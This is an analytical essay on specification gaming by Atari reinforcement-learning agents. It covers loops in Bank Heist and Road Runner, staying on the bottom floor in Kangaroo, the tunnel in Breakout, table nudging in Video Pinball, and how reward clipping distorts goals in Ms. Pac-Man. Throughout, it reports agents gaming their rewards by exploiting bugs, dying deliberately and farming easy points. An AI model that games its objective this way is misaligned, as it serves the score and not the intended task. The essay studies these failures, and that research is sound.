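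Some games do not start until the player presses a particular button, usually Fire, and many of them require it again after each lost life. Toromanoff and colleagues call this "definitely not a bug", since a general agent should learn to press the button. Until it does, it fills its memory with useless steps. An agent that moves at random 5% of the time, with 18 actions to choose from, will randomly pick the right one only once every 360 decisions on average, or every 24 seconds.

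It is unclear which of these faults current ALE releases have fixed. The researchers describe their own workarounds, so new experiments need checks for long stretches without reward and for impossibly large penalties. The treasure room curse should remain in every release, because it is a bug in the original game and an accurate emulator has to reproduce it.

### Time limits and human records

Toromanoff and colleagues dealt with freezes by ending an episode after five minutes without any reward. A frozen game then adds at most 4,500 steps to the replay memory, less than half a percent of its capacity. This let them raise the limit on total playing time from the usual 30 minutes to 100 hours, which is practically no limit.

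There were two reasons for wanting to remove the 30-minute limit. In easy games such as Atlantis, good agents never die, so they all have nearly the same score when time runs out, and comparing them means little. People who set records on these games play for hours, so an agent limited to 30 minutes could not match their scores.

Most earlier claims of superhuman play used a much lower standard, the scores of a human tester whom Toromanoff and colleagues regard as a beginner. In Montezuma's Revenge, that standard is 4,753 points, about 0.4% of the record. They proposed measuring agents against world records instead:

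s = (a − r) / |w − r|

Here a is the agent's score, r is the score from random moves and w is the world record. A score of 100% matches the record. Even the nearly one million points gained through the Q*bert bug come to only about 40%, since the record is 2.4 million.

The change of standard lowered the median of Rainbow's published scores from about 200% to 4.2%, and those scores beat the record in two games. Toromanoff and colleagues then retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no information about lives. They compared it with Rainbow-IQN under three time limits on the 58 games that have a registered record.

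| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, games above the record | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| 100 hours | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Longer games helped the agents in a few cases but barely changed the median, so the time limit does not explain why they scored so far below the records. Three of Rainbow-IQN's four wins, in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, came in games that it was still playing after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues counted each of these as 200% of the record when averaging. These wins are valid under the rules, but they depend at least as much on the agent never tiring as on its skill.

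The five-minute rule does not stop an agent that keeps earning points without progressing through the game. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, and the agent learned to collect it repeatedly until time ran out, ending with a poor score. Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in several other games, including Elevator Action and Krull, where Hausknecht and colleagues' evolved networks had also found loops. Value-based agents therefore also get into score loops, at least when the points are easy to reach.

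## Road Runner and Kangaroo: collecting easy points instead of advancing

In Road Runner and Kangaroo, an agent can keep earning points near the start of the game without learning to get much further. The evidence that value-based agents do this is indirect. DeepMind researchers report that value-based agents use an exploit in Road Runner, but the clearest description of such an exploit comes from work with a policy-gradient agent. In Kangaroo, the agents that researchers saw staying on the bottom floor were all policy-gradient agents.

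### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a side-scrolling game with characters from the Warner Bros. cartoons, the player controls a bird that the Coyote constantly chases. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. Touching the Coyote is the main way to lose a life, but on level 1 the player can easily outrun him.

*Trial without Error*, a paper by William Saunders and three colleagues on human oversight of learning agents, explains why an agent may learn to die there anyway. If the bird dies at a precise moment, the player has to repeat part of level 1. An agent that has practised level 1 earns more points from this repeat than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent loses a life to get the repeat, unlike the agent in Q*bert that jumped off the pyramid with no net loss of lives.

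The researchers clipped rewards only for their value-based agent and did not clip them in Road Runner, so the agent in these Road Runner experiments was very probably A3C. They trained a second network to block deaths on level 1, but this did not reliably end the exploit.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents in Road Runner typically reach superhuman scores with a "score exploit" that differs greatly from human play. The paper does not describe the exploit, but cites *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, the DeepMind paper on exploration bonuses, for it.

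Both agents are value-based. PDD DQN combines several improvements on DQN and learns only from its own play. DQfD first trains on recordings of a human player and keeps those recordings in its replay memory permanently. In Road Runner, PDD DQN averaged 51,688 points and DQfD averaged 50,200. The human player scored between 8,400 and 20,200, and a network that only imitated the human's moves scored 8,795.

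"Superhuman" here means better than one person who played five games. The recordings of those games contain 5,574 steps, or about six minutes of play if each step covers four frames, as it does for the agents. The agents' scores come from the best three million steps of training.

DQfD's result is still informative because its training pushes it to prefer the human's moves in the recorded situations, and the human did not use the exploit. DQfD scored higher than PDD DQN for the first 36 million steps, and after that the two scored equally well. This would be expected if both agents eventually learned the same exploit, although similar scores do not prove similar behaviour.

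Hester and colleagues replaced each reward with the logarithm of one plus its size, keeping its sign, instead of clipping it. Large rewards still count for more than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. Ten awards of 100 points count almost seven times as much as a single award of 1,000, although both add the same amount to the score. This favours a familiar stretch with many small awards over a harder one with a few large awards.

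### When dying pays

An example with invented numbers shows how dying can be the better choice. Suppose an agent with clipped rewards and γ = 0.99 is near the end of level 1. If it dies, three seconds pass before play resumes. It then earns one point every ten decisions for 20 seconds, which brings it back to the same place. The points from one repeat have a return of

0.99^45 × (0.99^10 + 0.99^20 + ... + 0.99^300) ≈ 5.7.

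Repeating this forever would raise the return only to 5.9, so having more than one spare life makes little difference to the agent.

If the agent goes on to level 2 instead, its return depends on how fast it earns points there. If it earns one point every d decisions on average, the return is 0.99^d / (1 − 0.99^d).

| Points on level 2 | Return from going on | Return from dying if play continues | Return from dying if a lost life ends the episode |
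|---|---|---|---|
| One every 4 seconds | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0 |
| One every 2 seconds | 2.8 | 5.9 | 0 |
| One every second | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| As many as on level 1 | 9.5 | 5.9 | 0 |

If play continues after a death, the better choice changes at about one point per second. The agent does not have to play level 2 as well as level 1, because it loses three seconds each time it dies.

In this example, an agent that mastered level 2 would do much better than one that kept dying on level 1, so dying is a local optimum. *Trial without Error* also calls the exploit in the real game a local optimum. An agent needs practice on level 2 to master it, but it gets hardly any if it keeps dying on level 1. Hester and colleagues' agents made only 1% of their moves at random, so an agent that had learned the right moment to die would rarely miss it. Its replay memory would fill up with experience from level 1,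 and its Q-values for going on would still reflect its results as a beginner.

Saunders and his colleagues write that a human player would never get stuck this way. One likely reason is that people expect to improve and will accept a few bad games on level 2 to learn it. Q-values don't include the benefit of learning from those games.

### Ending the episode at a lost life

Ending training episodes when the agent loses a life should discourage the exploit. Dying is then worth 0, as the last column of the table shows, so even a poor result on level 2 is better than dying.

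The simplest explanation for the exploit is that a death did not end the episode during training. *Trial without Error* describes one comparison in which the agent received a penalty for dying on level 1. The penalty was larger than the best return from a whole episode, so it always outweighed the points the agent could collect after dying. If a death had ended the episode, the penalty would not have needed to outweigh any later points.

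Hester and colleagues do not state whether they ended episodes at a lost life. If they did, their agents may have found a different exploit that does not require dying, even though both are called a "score exploit".

An agent could also benefit from the replay without having learned to seek it. If its test games continue after a death, as those of DeepMind's 2015 DQN did, an agent that happens to die at the right moment will repeat part of level 1 and score extra points. But the timing has to be precise, so such accidents seem unlikely to explain scores two and a half times the best human score. Training the same agent under both rules and counting its deaths on level 1 would help distinguish these explanations.

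### Punching monkeys in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who starts on the lowest of four floors and must rescue her joey from monkeys on the top floor. To get there, she goes right along the bottom floor, left along the next, and so on, while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to earn points: punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching the joey.

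Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that Kangaroo agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead of climbing. They trained their agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 20 million frames. Some agents learned from screen images, and others from a list of the objects on the screen, their positions, and relations such as the distance between two objects. The researchers converted the trained networks of the object-based agents into decision trees so that a person could follow the reasons for each move.

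Neither kind of agent completed the level. Delfosse and colleagues say this is because punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing to the joey. To change the behaviour, they gave some of the object-based agents an extra reward for progress. An agent received 1 for each pixel it moved in the right direction along its current floor and 0.2 for each pixel it moved up, and it lost the same amount for moving the wrong way. These "guided" agents reached a level-completion score of 100%.

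Besides receiving the additional reward, the guided agents had information about only the two nearest objects. Delfosse and colleagues also removed ten of the 18 joystick actions, including every one that combines the punch button with a stick movement. The agents could therefore no longer punch while moving, which may have made punching less attractive even without the additional reward.

A reward for progress can also create new loopholes. In the published code for Kangaroo, the agent gets no progress reward, positive or negative, just after losing a life. If the kangaroo then restarts lower down, it can climb the same stretch and collect the progress reward again. Dying repeatedly could therefore earn the agent more reward, much as it does in Road Runner. The guided agents evidently did not settle for this, since they completed the level. In Skiing, however, Delfosse and colleagues first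 tried an extra reward meant to guide the skier between pairs of flags, and the agent learned to stop between two flags. They had to add a reward for speed as well.

### Whether staying low is sensible play

One could object that an agent that stays low is playing well, because its task is to score points and the rescue of the joey is only the game's story. If punching monkeys earns more than climbing, the agent has found the right strategy and any fault is in the scoring.

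The published scores do not support this defence.

| Source | Player | Kangaroo score |
|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | PPO from object positions, guided | 4,050 |
| | PPO from object positions, unguided | 2,777 |
| | PPO from images, sticky actions, unclipped rewards | 790 |
| | PPO from images, no sticky actions, clipped rewards | 13,297 |
| | Human reference score | 3,035 |
| Hester and colleagues | PDD DQN (value-based) | 13,567 |
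| | DQfD (value-based) | 14,682 |
| | Human player, worst and best of five games | 12,400 and 36,300 |

The guided agents climbed and outscored the unguided agents, which did not climb. The size of the gap is uncertain because each group had only three training runs and the unguided runs differed widely. Still, a better-scoring policy was available to the unguided agents. They had all the information and joystick actions that the guided agents had, and more, so they could have played the same way, and the human player's best game earned 13 times their average score.

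The scores are weaker evidence of how value-based agents play. Hester and colleagues' two agents scored far more than the unguided agents, but so did a PPO agent trained from images with clipped rewards and without sticky actions. Neither paper describes how these high-scoring agents played Kangaroo, so they may have climbed, or they may have punched many monkeys.

The existence of a better-scoring policy also does not show whether the agents failed at their training objective. Delfosse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which can favour staying low. Suppose an agent can punch a monkey every five seconds, or every 75 decisions, and each punch counts as 1. Its discounted return from staying is about 0.89. Suppose also that reaching the joey takes 20 seconds, with no points on the way, and that the agent can go back to punching monkeys afterwards. The rescue would then have to be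 worth about 17 punches to justify the trip, but with clipped rewards a single award for it could count as at most 1.

The guided agents' higher scores cannot show whether this was the reason, because those agents trained on a different reward. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *HackAtari*, where they alter Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. They agree that Kangaroo can reward punching more than the rescue, but one of their experiments suggests another cause.

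Removing the monkeys and the coconuts let the kangaroo walk to the joey without danger. People's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. PPO agents trained on the ordinary game dropped from 1,838 to 0, and those trained on the altered game from the beginning also scored 0. With no monkeys to punch, the agents trained on the altered game would have done better with any reward for climbing, however heavily discounted, but they never learned to reach one.

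Agents therefore stay on the bottom floor both because punching monkeys earns points and because they have trouble finding the rewards higher up. These agents trained for only ten million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount, so longer training might have helped. Blüml and colleagues later tested agents trained for 200 million frames, including DQN and two other value-based agents, on altered versions of 17 games. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games, but this result is an average over many games and does not show that a DQN playing Kangaroo stays on the bottom floor.

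The progress reward addresses both problems. Agents receive it immediately, so discounting barely reduces it, and even random moves earn some of it from the first steps. Its success in Kangaroo therefore does not show whether the agents had stayed low because the discounted reward for climbing was too small or because they had never discovered that reward.

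## Breakout and Video Pinball: letting the ball score without the player

In Breakout and Video Pinball, a DQN learned to get the ball into a place where it keeps scoring while the player does very little. The evidence here is about DQN itself, because researchers watched trained networks play and examined what they had learned. Although the same kind of training produced both strategies, the one in Breakout became a showpiece of the method, while the one in Video Pinball was suspected of being a cheat.

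### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a turn when the ball gets past the paddle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reprints the results from DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper, in which the agent averaged 401 points in games of up to five minutes, compared with 32 for a human tester and 1.7 for random moves.

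DQN learned to aim at one side of the wall until it had opened a narrow tunnel through it. The ball then went through the tunnel and bounced between the ceiling and the back of the wall, knocking out bricks without the paddle. *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a Google blog post by DeepMind's Kumaran and Hassabis, gives the tunnel as an example of "surprisingly far-sighted strategies" that let DQN reach the maximum score. The claim about the maximum score is wrong for Breakout, which has two screens of bricks. DQN's average of 401 points is less than one screen is worth.

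It is also debatable whether digging a tunnel is far-sighted. The post opens by suggesting that a human player might give up immediate rewards for a higher overall score, but an agent gives up very little by digging a tunnel, since every brick in it earns a reward.

Zahavy and colleagues explain that the tunnel brings many points while keeping the ball safe, and that discounting makes it more attractive because the points come quickly. The number of bricks is fixed, so a player who never missed the ball would eventually clear the screen with or without a tunnel. Without discounting, the tunnel would only save that player time. The higher rows are worth more points on the screen, but this doesn't affect training because clipping reduces the reward for every brick to 1.

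To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose ordinary play hits a brick every two seconds, or every 30 decisions, and never loses the ball. With γ = 0.99, playing this way forever has a return of about 2.8, as in the example of the gems in Montezuma's Revenge.

Suppose also that a ball above the wall hits a brick every five decisions and stays there for ten seconds. The return at the moment the tunnel opens is then

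0.99^5 + 0.99^10 + ... + 0.99^150 ≈ 15.1,

plus about 0.6 for the ordinary play that follows. Digging takes time, though, and aiming at one column may mean hitting bricks less often.

| Bricks left in the tunnel | Return from digging at the ordinary rate | Return from digging at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
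| 0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

If aiming takes no extra time, digging beats ordinary play from the first brick. If aiming halves the rate, digging is better only once three or fewer bricks are left, so ordinary play would first have to remove some of the column by chance. In both cases, the agent starts digging when the tunnel is at most 12 seconds from completion. The example leaves out the risk of missing the ball, and including it would make the tunnel more attractive.

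### Inside the Breakout network

Zahavy and colleagues trained a DQN, let it play and recorded 120,000 game states. For each state, they stored the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes its Q-values. They used t-SNE to draw a map on which states with similar numbers lie close together. By colouring the map according to the position of the ball, the number of missing bricks and other features, they could work out what the states in each cluster had in common. They also applied the method to Seaquest and Pac-Man.

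On the Breakout map, three clusters contain states in which the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. In the first, the ball is heading for the tunnel; in the second, it is on the right of the screen; and in the third, it is bouncing back from the tunnel. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open. The network's value estimates rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and peaked when the last one disappeared, as in the table.

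Once the tunnel was open, play moved to clusters that differ mainly in whether the ball is above or below the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues describe this as a two-stage policy in which the agent first carves the tunnel and then keeps the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. This behavior does not require a plan, because the Q-values increase on the way to the tunnel and the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value at each step.

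One of the later clusters comes from a bug that sometimes lets the ball through a tunnel that still has bricks in it. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the bug to the emulator. The network grouped these states separately and gave them values as high as those for a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned how the game behaves, beyond what the screen looks like. The training target should produce this result, because it depends on the rewards that follow a state, and a ball that slips through earns the same rewards as any other ball above the wall.

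Because the bug leads to rewards, a DQN could learn to use it deliberately. The cluster does not show that this DQN did, since a ball that got through by accident would have looked the same on the map.

### The last bricks

The agent played worse as the wall emptied. With only a few bricks left, the ball often settled into a fixed path that hit none of them, and the map shows the agent repeatedly returning to the same states.

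Zahavy and colleagues say the agent is stuck in a local optimum. This loop earns nothing, unlike those in Road Runner and Kangaroo, so an agent with accurate Q-values would try to break out of it for even a single brick. The loop is therefore a failure to learn. It probably continues because the paddle meets the ball in the same place on every circuit, so the network receives the same images and makes the same moves, and only a well-timed random move changes the angle. Since the next brick may be many seconds away, small errors in the Q-values probably decide which move the agent makes.

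Zahavy and colleagues reported in 2016 that the best networks scored around 450 of a possible 896 points, or two screens of 448. Those maximums appear to come from the arcade original. The Atari 2600 version has six rows of 18 bricks, worth 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7 points, so one screen is worth 18 × 24 = 432 points and two are worth 864. By either count, the networks' scores stopped near the start of the second screen.

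Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the agents stopped there because the network relies on the score digits at the top of the screen. The second screen looks like the first except for those digits, so the network may not recognize a situation it has already mastered. In several games, their saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the network's value estimates, highlighted the score digits. The researchers suggested training an agent with the digits removed from its input.

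The maps support only part of this explanation. In training, a high score usually means the wall is nearly empty, so the digits help the agent estimate how many points are still to come. But if a different score raised or lowered all the Q-values equally, the agent would still choose the same moves. A more direct test would be to change the displayed score to 432 at the start of the first screen and see whether a trained agent still plays well.

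Lack of practice could explain the same scores, because an agent that averages 401 points rarely gets far into the second screen, and the fixed path keeps it on the first one even longer. Lack of time is a less likely cause. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, DQN averaged only 304 points in games of up to 30 minutes that began at positions from a human expert's play. That figure excludes any points the expert scored before the agent took over, so it slightly understates how far the agent got.

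### Relevance heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined agents for both games in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Nature Communications, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. In machine learning, the name refers to a system that gets the right answers from a cue unrelated to the task.

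Their main example is a program that recognized pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data carried a small source tag, and the program had learned to detect the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its classification changed from car to horse.

For the Atari games, they trained a public re-implementation of DQN rather than using DeepMind's own network. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among the pixels of its input. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its share of the Q-value, called its relevance, to the neurons that feed into it:

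R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i, and z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributed to neuron j in the next layer. The fraction is that contribution divided by everything neuron j received. For instance, if neuron j has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. When the calculation reaches the screen's pixels, their relevances add up to the original Q-value, and a heatmap shows which pixels received the most.

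A saliency map instead measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both methods on Breakout, the saliency maps were brightest around the ball rather than on it and did not respond to the tunnel. But a saliency map is a reasonable tool for the score digits, because the issue there is what happens when the digits change.

The heatmaps also showed how the tunnel strategy developed. The researchers trained six networks on Breakout, saved each one 200 times during training and showed every saved version the same recorded frames. Relevance first concentrated on the ball and a little later on the paddle. The tunnel area began to gain relevance about a fifth of the way through training and levelled off about two fifths of the way through. A network with one fully connected layer instead of two never reached this last stage. It missed about one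 ball in four, which leaves little chance of finishing a tunnel.

Even the fully trained agent often failed at the simple task of serving a new ball if it had lost the previous one late in the game with the paddle far from the centre. In one recorded case, the paddle was already at the right edge and the network kept outputting "move right". Because this changed nothing on the screen, the network's output stayed the same, and with random moves switched off the game never continued.

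In normal play, this agent made 10% of its moves at random. With four actions available, it would randomly press the serve button once every 40 decisions on average, or every 2.7 seconds, so the fault would barely affect its score. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network had trained on too few lost balls with the wall nearly empty. The agent had served correctly early in training, which makes it more plausible that a lack of practice also limited agents on the second screen.

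### Nudging the pinball table

In Video Pinball, the player uses two flippers at the bottom of the table to keep the ball in play. The player can also nudge the table to change the ball's course, but too much nudging causes a "tilt", which the game penalizes. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the trained agent ignored the flippers and steered the ball by nudging the table, without causing a tilt.

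The agent first worked the ball towards a passage at the top right, which the paper calls a pipe, and sent it through four times. Every pass earned points, and the fourth also earned an extra ball, although a caption in the main part of the paper calls this reward a multiplier. The agent then moved the ball to a similar pipe at the top left and bounced it back and forth there, scoring on every pass.

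Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the agent could do this "indefinitely", but in their recording the loop lasted somewhat less than a minute before the agent lost control. The recording lasts about 95 seconds. The agent spent roughly 30% of that time on the pipe at the top right and half of it on the loop at the top left. Then the ball bounced away and the agent had to start again.

The claim about the flippers rests partly on the heatmaps, where the flippers received hardly any relevance. The heatmaps alone are weak evidence, because they show which parts of the screen influence the Q-values, not which buttons the agent presses. The flippers are always in the same place, so an agent could time them by watching only the ball. The researchers also watched the games these heatmaps came from, which is better evidence. Counting how often the agent chose each action, or testing it with the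 flippers disabled, would be better still.

They also describe the play as highly strategic, because the agent secures an extra ball before it moves to the pipe at the top left, where each pass also increases a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. With γ = 0.99, though, the extra ball is worth almost nothing to the agent at that point. If the current ball stays in play for another 45 seconds, or 675 decisions, points from the next ball have a weight of 0.99^675, or about 0.001. The 2015 version of DQN also ended training episodes at a lost life, and under that rule an extra ball has no value. The agent probably changes sides because of what happens in the next few seconds. For example, a fifth pass on the right might earn fewer points than the fourth, or the ball might be easier to control on the left. Reading the rewards for each pass from the emulator would test the first possibility.

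### A score of 2,539%

Video Pinball has the highest score relative to a human among the 49 games in DeepMind's 2015 results, at 2,539%. The calculation is the same as for the world-record percentages, with the human tester's score in place of the record:

(42,684 − 16,257) / (17,298 − 16,257) ≈ 25.4

Video Pinball's percentage is high mostly because its denominator, the gap between the human tester's score and the score from random moves, is small. The tester scored only about 6% more than random moves did, presumably because the ball hits plenty of targets without skilful play. DQN scored about 2.5 times as much as the tester, compared with 12.6 times in Breakout, yet Breakout's percentage is lower, at 1,327%. If the tester had scored 1,000 points more in Video Pinball, DQN's result would have been about 1,295%, and the game would have ranked third behind Boxing and Breakout.

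In the longer games that began from a human expert's positions, humans averaged 15,641 points, below the 20,452 from random moves. Comparison with people is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent plays Video Pinball. It is also uncertain whether DeepMind's agent earned its 42,684 points by nudging, because the description of that strategy comes from a separately trained copy.

### Insight or cheating

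In the main text, Lapuschkin and colleagues present the tunnel as a beautiful example of strategic learning but list the nudging with the horse tags as undesired behaviour. They point out that human Breakout players dig tunnels too, whereas a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves. They are more lenient in the appendix, where they write that either strategy might look like cheating because neither matches people's idea of how to play, but that both are clever ways to maximize long-term reward from the agent's point of view.

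The training gives no basis for treating the Breakout and Video Pinball strategies differently. In both games, the agent moved the ball to a place where clipped rewards came quickly and there was little risk of losing it. A bug is no reason to judge Video Pinball more harshly, because the documented bug is in Breakout. Nudging in Video Pinball is an ordinary control that the game's designers provided, with a penalty for overuse.

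The comparison with Clever Hans also fits poorly. The horse detector's test results were misleading because its cue would be missing from most pictures outside the data. Nudging does score points in Video Pinball, the only game the agent has to play. The comparison would fit only if the agent were meant for real pinball tables or a later version of the game with a stricter tilt. If Zahavy and colleagues are right about the score digits, Breakout is a better example of a Clever Hans effect, since the agent would be relying on a cue that stops working on the second screen.

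Starting an agent from unfamiliar positions may not reliably distinguish a sound strategy from a trick. When DQN started from the human expert's positions, it kept about three quarters of its Breakout score but fell to 20,228 points in Video Pinball, no better than random moves. Double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values, scored 148,884 in Video Pinball under the same conditions. It trained on the same clipped rewards, so DQN's drop may reflect a poorly trained network more than a weakness of nudging. The paper does not describe how either agent played.

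Changing the rules would be a more direct test, like pasting the source tag onto the Ferrari. A stricter tilt would probably ruin the nudging strategy, but unbreakable bricks along the sides of the wall would probably ruin the tunnel too. The result depends on which changes leave the agent with the same task, and the researchers have to decide that before they run the test. For pinball, real machines provide a natural standard, and they limit nudging much more strictly. This is a sensible reason to object to the agent's play, but the stricter limit was never part of the game or its reward.

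It would be easier to test whether the agent missed a better way to play. Researchers could train a second agent with nudging switched off, so that it had to learn the flippers, and then continue its training on the normal game. If it ended up with a higher discounted return than the nudging agent, nudging was a local optimum. If it went back to nudging, that would suggest the game's scoring favors nudging. A version of Double DQN with adjusted settings averaged 367,824 points from the human starting positions, so much higher scores are possible, but it may have reached them by nudging as well.

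## Ms. Pac-Man: what agents ignore when every reward counts the same

In Ms. Pac-Man, most of the available points come from eating ghosts, but an agent trained with reward clipping gets the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. When DeepMind researchers trained a value-based agent without clipping, it learned to hunt the ghosts. In other games, removing clipping lowered the score, sometimes because the agent chose a different strategy and sometimes because it learned almost nothing.

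### What a ghost is worth

The player steers Ms. Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets while ghosts chase her. After eating an energy pill, she can eat the ghosts for a short time. A player's guide, *Beat It! Ms. Pac-Man [2600]*, lists 10 points for a pellet and 50 for an energy pill. The four ghosts eaten on one pill are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The total of 3,000 equals 300 pellets, or about two mazes' worth. When each reward is clipped to 1, the four ghosts count as 4 and the 300 pellets as 300.

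| In one maze | Number | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets | about 150 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Energy pills | 4 | 200 | 4 |
| Ghosts, if the player eats all four on every pill | 16 | 12,000 | 16 |

Excluding fruit, ghosts can supply 88% of the points but only 9% of the clipped reward. A piece of fruit can be worth up to 5,000 points, but like each ghost, it counts as 1 after clipping.

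Suppose an agent eats a pellet every four decisions, and catching a ghost would take it 30 decisions through empty corridors. With rewards clipped to 1 and γ = 0.99, the seven pellets it could eat in that time have a discounted return of about 6.0, while the ghost has a return of 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the agent should stay with the pellets. Without clipping, the return is about 60 points for the pellets and 148 for the ghost, or 1,184 if it is the fourth ghost eaten on one energy pill. An agent trained with clipping still has a reason to eat energy pills, because they make the ghosts harmless, and it will eat a ghost that is in its way.

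*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent trained on clipped rewards optimizes the frequency of rewards instead of their sum. The paper gives a pellet's value as 25 points, which disagrees with the guide but doesn't affect the argument.

### Rescaling the targets

Without clipping, large rewards cause large errors in the predicted Q-values, which cause large changes to the network's weights. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculate that doubling the training targets quadruples the changes to the network's lower layers. When they trained without clipping, the typical size of these changes varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so a single learning rate could not suit every game. Clipping reduced the factor to nearly 10,000.

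Their alternative, Pop-Art, keeps the original rewards and rescales the target y:

ỹ = (y − μ) / σ

Here μ is a running average of past targets and σ is their standard deviation. The network learns to predict ỹ, and multiplying its output by σ and adding μ gives the Q-value in points.

Updating μ and σ alone would change every Q-value. Suppose μ is 50, σ is 10 and the network's output for some action is 2, so the Q-value is 70. If a large reward then moves μ to 60 and σ to 20, the same output would give a Q-value of 100, although the agent has learned nothing new about that action. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer's weights at the same time, so the output becomes 0.5 and the Q-value stays at 70.

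This correction matters most when large values are rare. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested it on a network that learned to read binary numbers up to 1,023, with 65,535 as every thousandth example. Without the correction, the network made large errors on the smaller numbers each time after it saw 65,535.

Pop-Art kept the typical size of the weight changes between about 1 and 20 in 95% of the Atari games. It uses the same μ and σ for every action, so it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value. The agent is therefore trained to maximize the discounted sum of the actual points.

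### Better at Ms. Pac-Man, worse at Star Gunner

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN with Pop-Art for 200 million frames on each of 57 games and tested it in 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. They took the clipped agent's scores from an earlier paper, so small differences between the two agents' scores may have other causes.

| Game | Random moves | Human | Clipped | Pop-Art, unclipped |
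|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 15,089 | 5,237 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 4,757 | 7,492 | 483 |
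| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's gain over random play rose from 36% to 70% of the human player's. Pong serves as a check because its rewards all lie between −1 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. Its scores with and without clipping are almost equal.

The scores in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor, and the unclipped score in Chopper Command, are lower than those from random moves. These agents failed to learn the game. A different view of which points matter can't explain the low scores, since random moves would have earned more points. The agents may have failed because a few large rewards made σ so big that ordinary rewards had little effect on training. With σ at 500, for example, a 10-point reward changes the target by only 0.02, which is easily lost among the network's errors.

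In Time Pilot, by contrast, the unclipped agent learned a sensible strategy, closer to how the game was designed to be played, but scored less. It quickly shot the mothership, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer play earned more over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, because the points for the mothership come soon, while the disadvantage of advancing comes too late to carry much weight.

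In Q*bert, removing clipping also makes an exploit more rewarding relative to changing cubes. Jumping off the pyramid with Coily every ten seconds has a return of 0.28 with clipping and 142 without it, since each kill is worth 500 points. Changing a cube one second away has an unclipped return of about 21. An agent that can change one cube per second would still get a higher return by clearing the pyramid, about 278 including the end-of-round bonus. The agent trained with Pop-Art evidently didn't rely on the jump, which would have earned 90,000 points in half an hour.

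The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that its score relative to the human player's rose by a median of 0.4% and a mean of 34%. The count and the median agree with the raw scores in their appendix, but the mean does not. In Video Pinball, the gap between human and random scores is so small that the agent's loss comes to almost 18,000 percentage points. That loss alone lowers the mean by about 315 points, while all the gains together raise it by only about 104. The median is the better guide, and it shows almost no overall change.

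### The bonus box in Pac-Man

Zahavy and colleagues looked for the effect of clipping inside a trained DQN. Judging by the rewards they list, the game appears to have been Pac-Man, the predecessor of Ms. Pac-Man. An ordinary brick, their term for a pellet, was worth 1 point, each of the four bonus bricks in the corners was worth 5, and a box that occasionally appeared for a short time was worth 100. On their map of game states, those with the box visible formed a separate cluster, so the network could tell them apart. However, it gave these states a lower value, which the researchers consider a clear effect of clipping.

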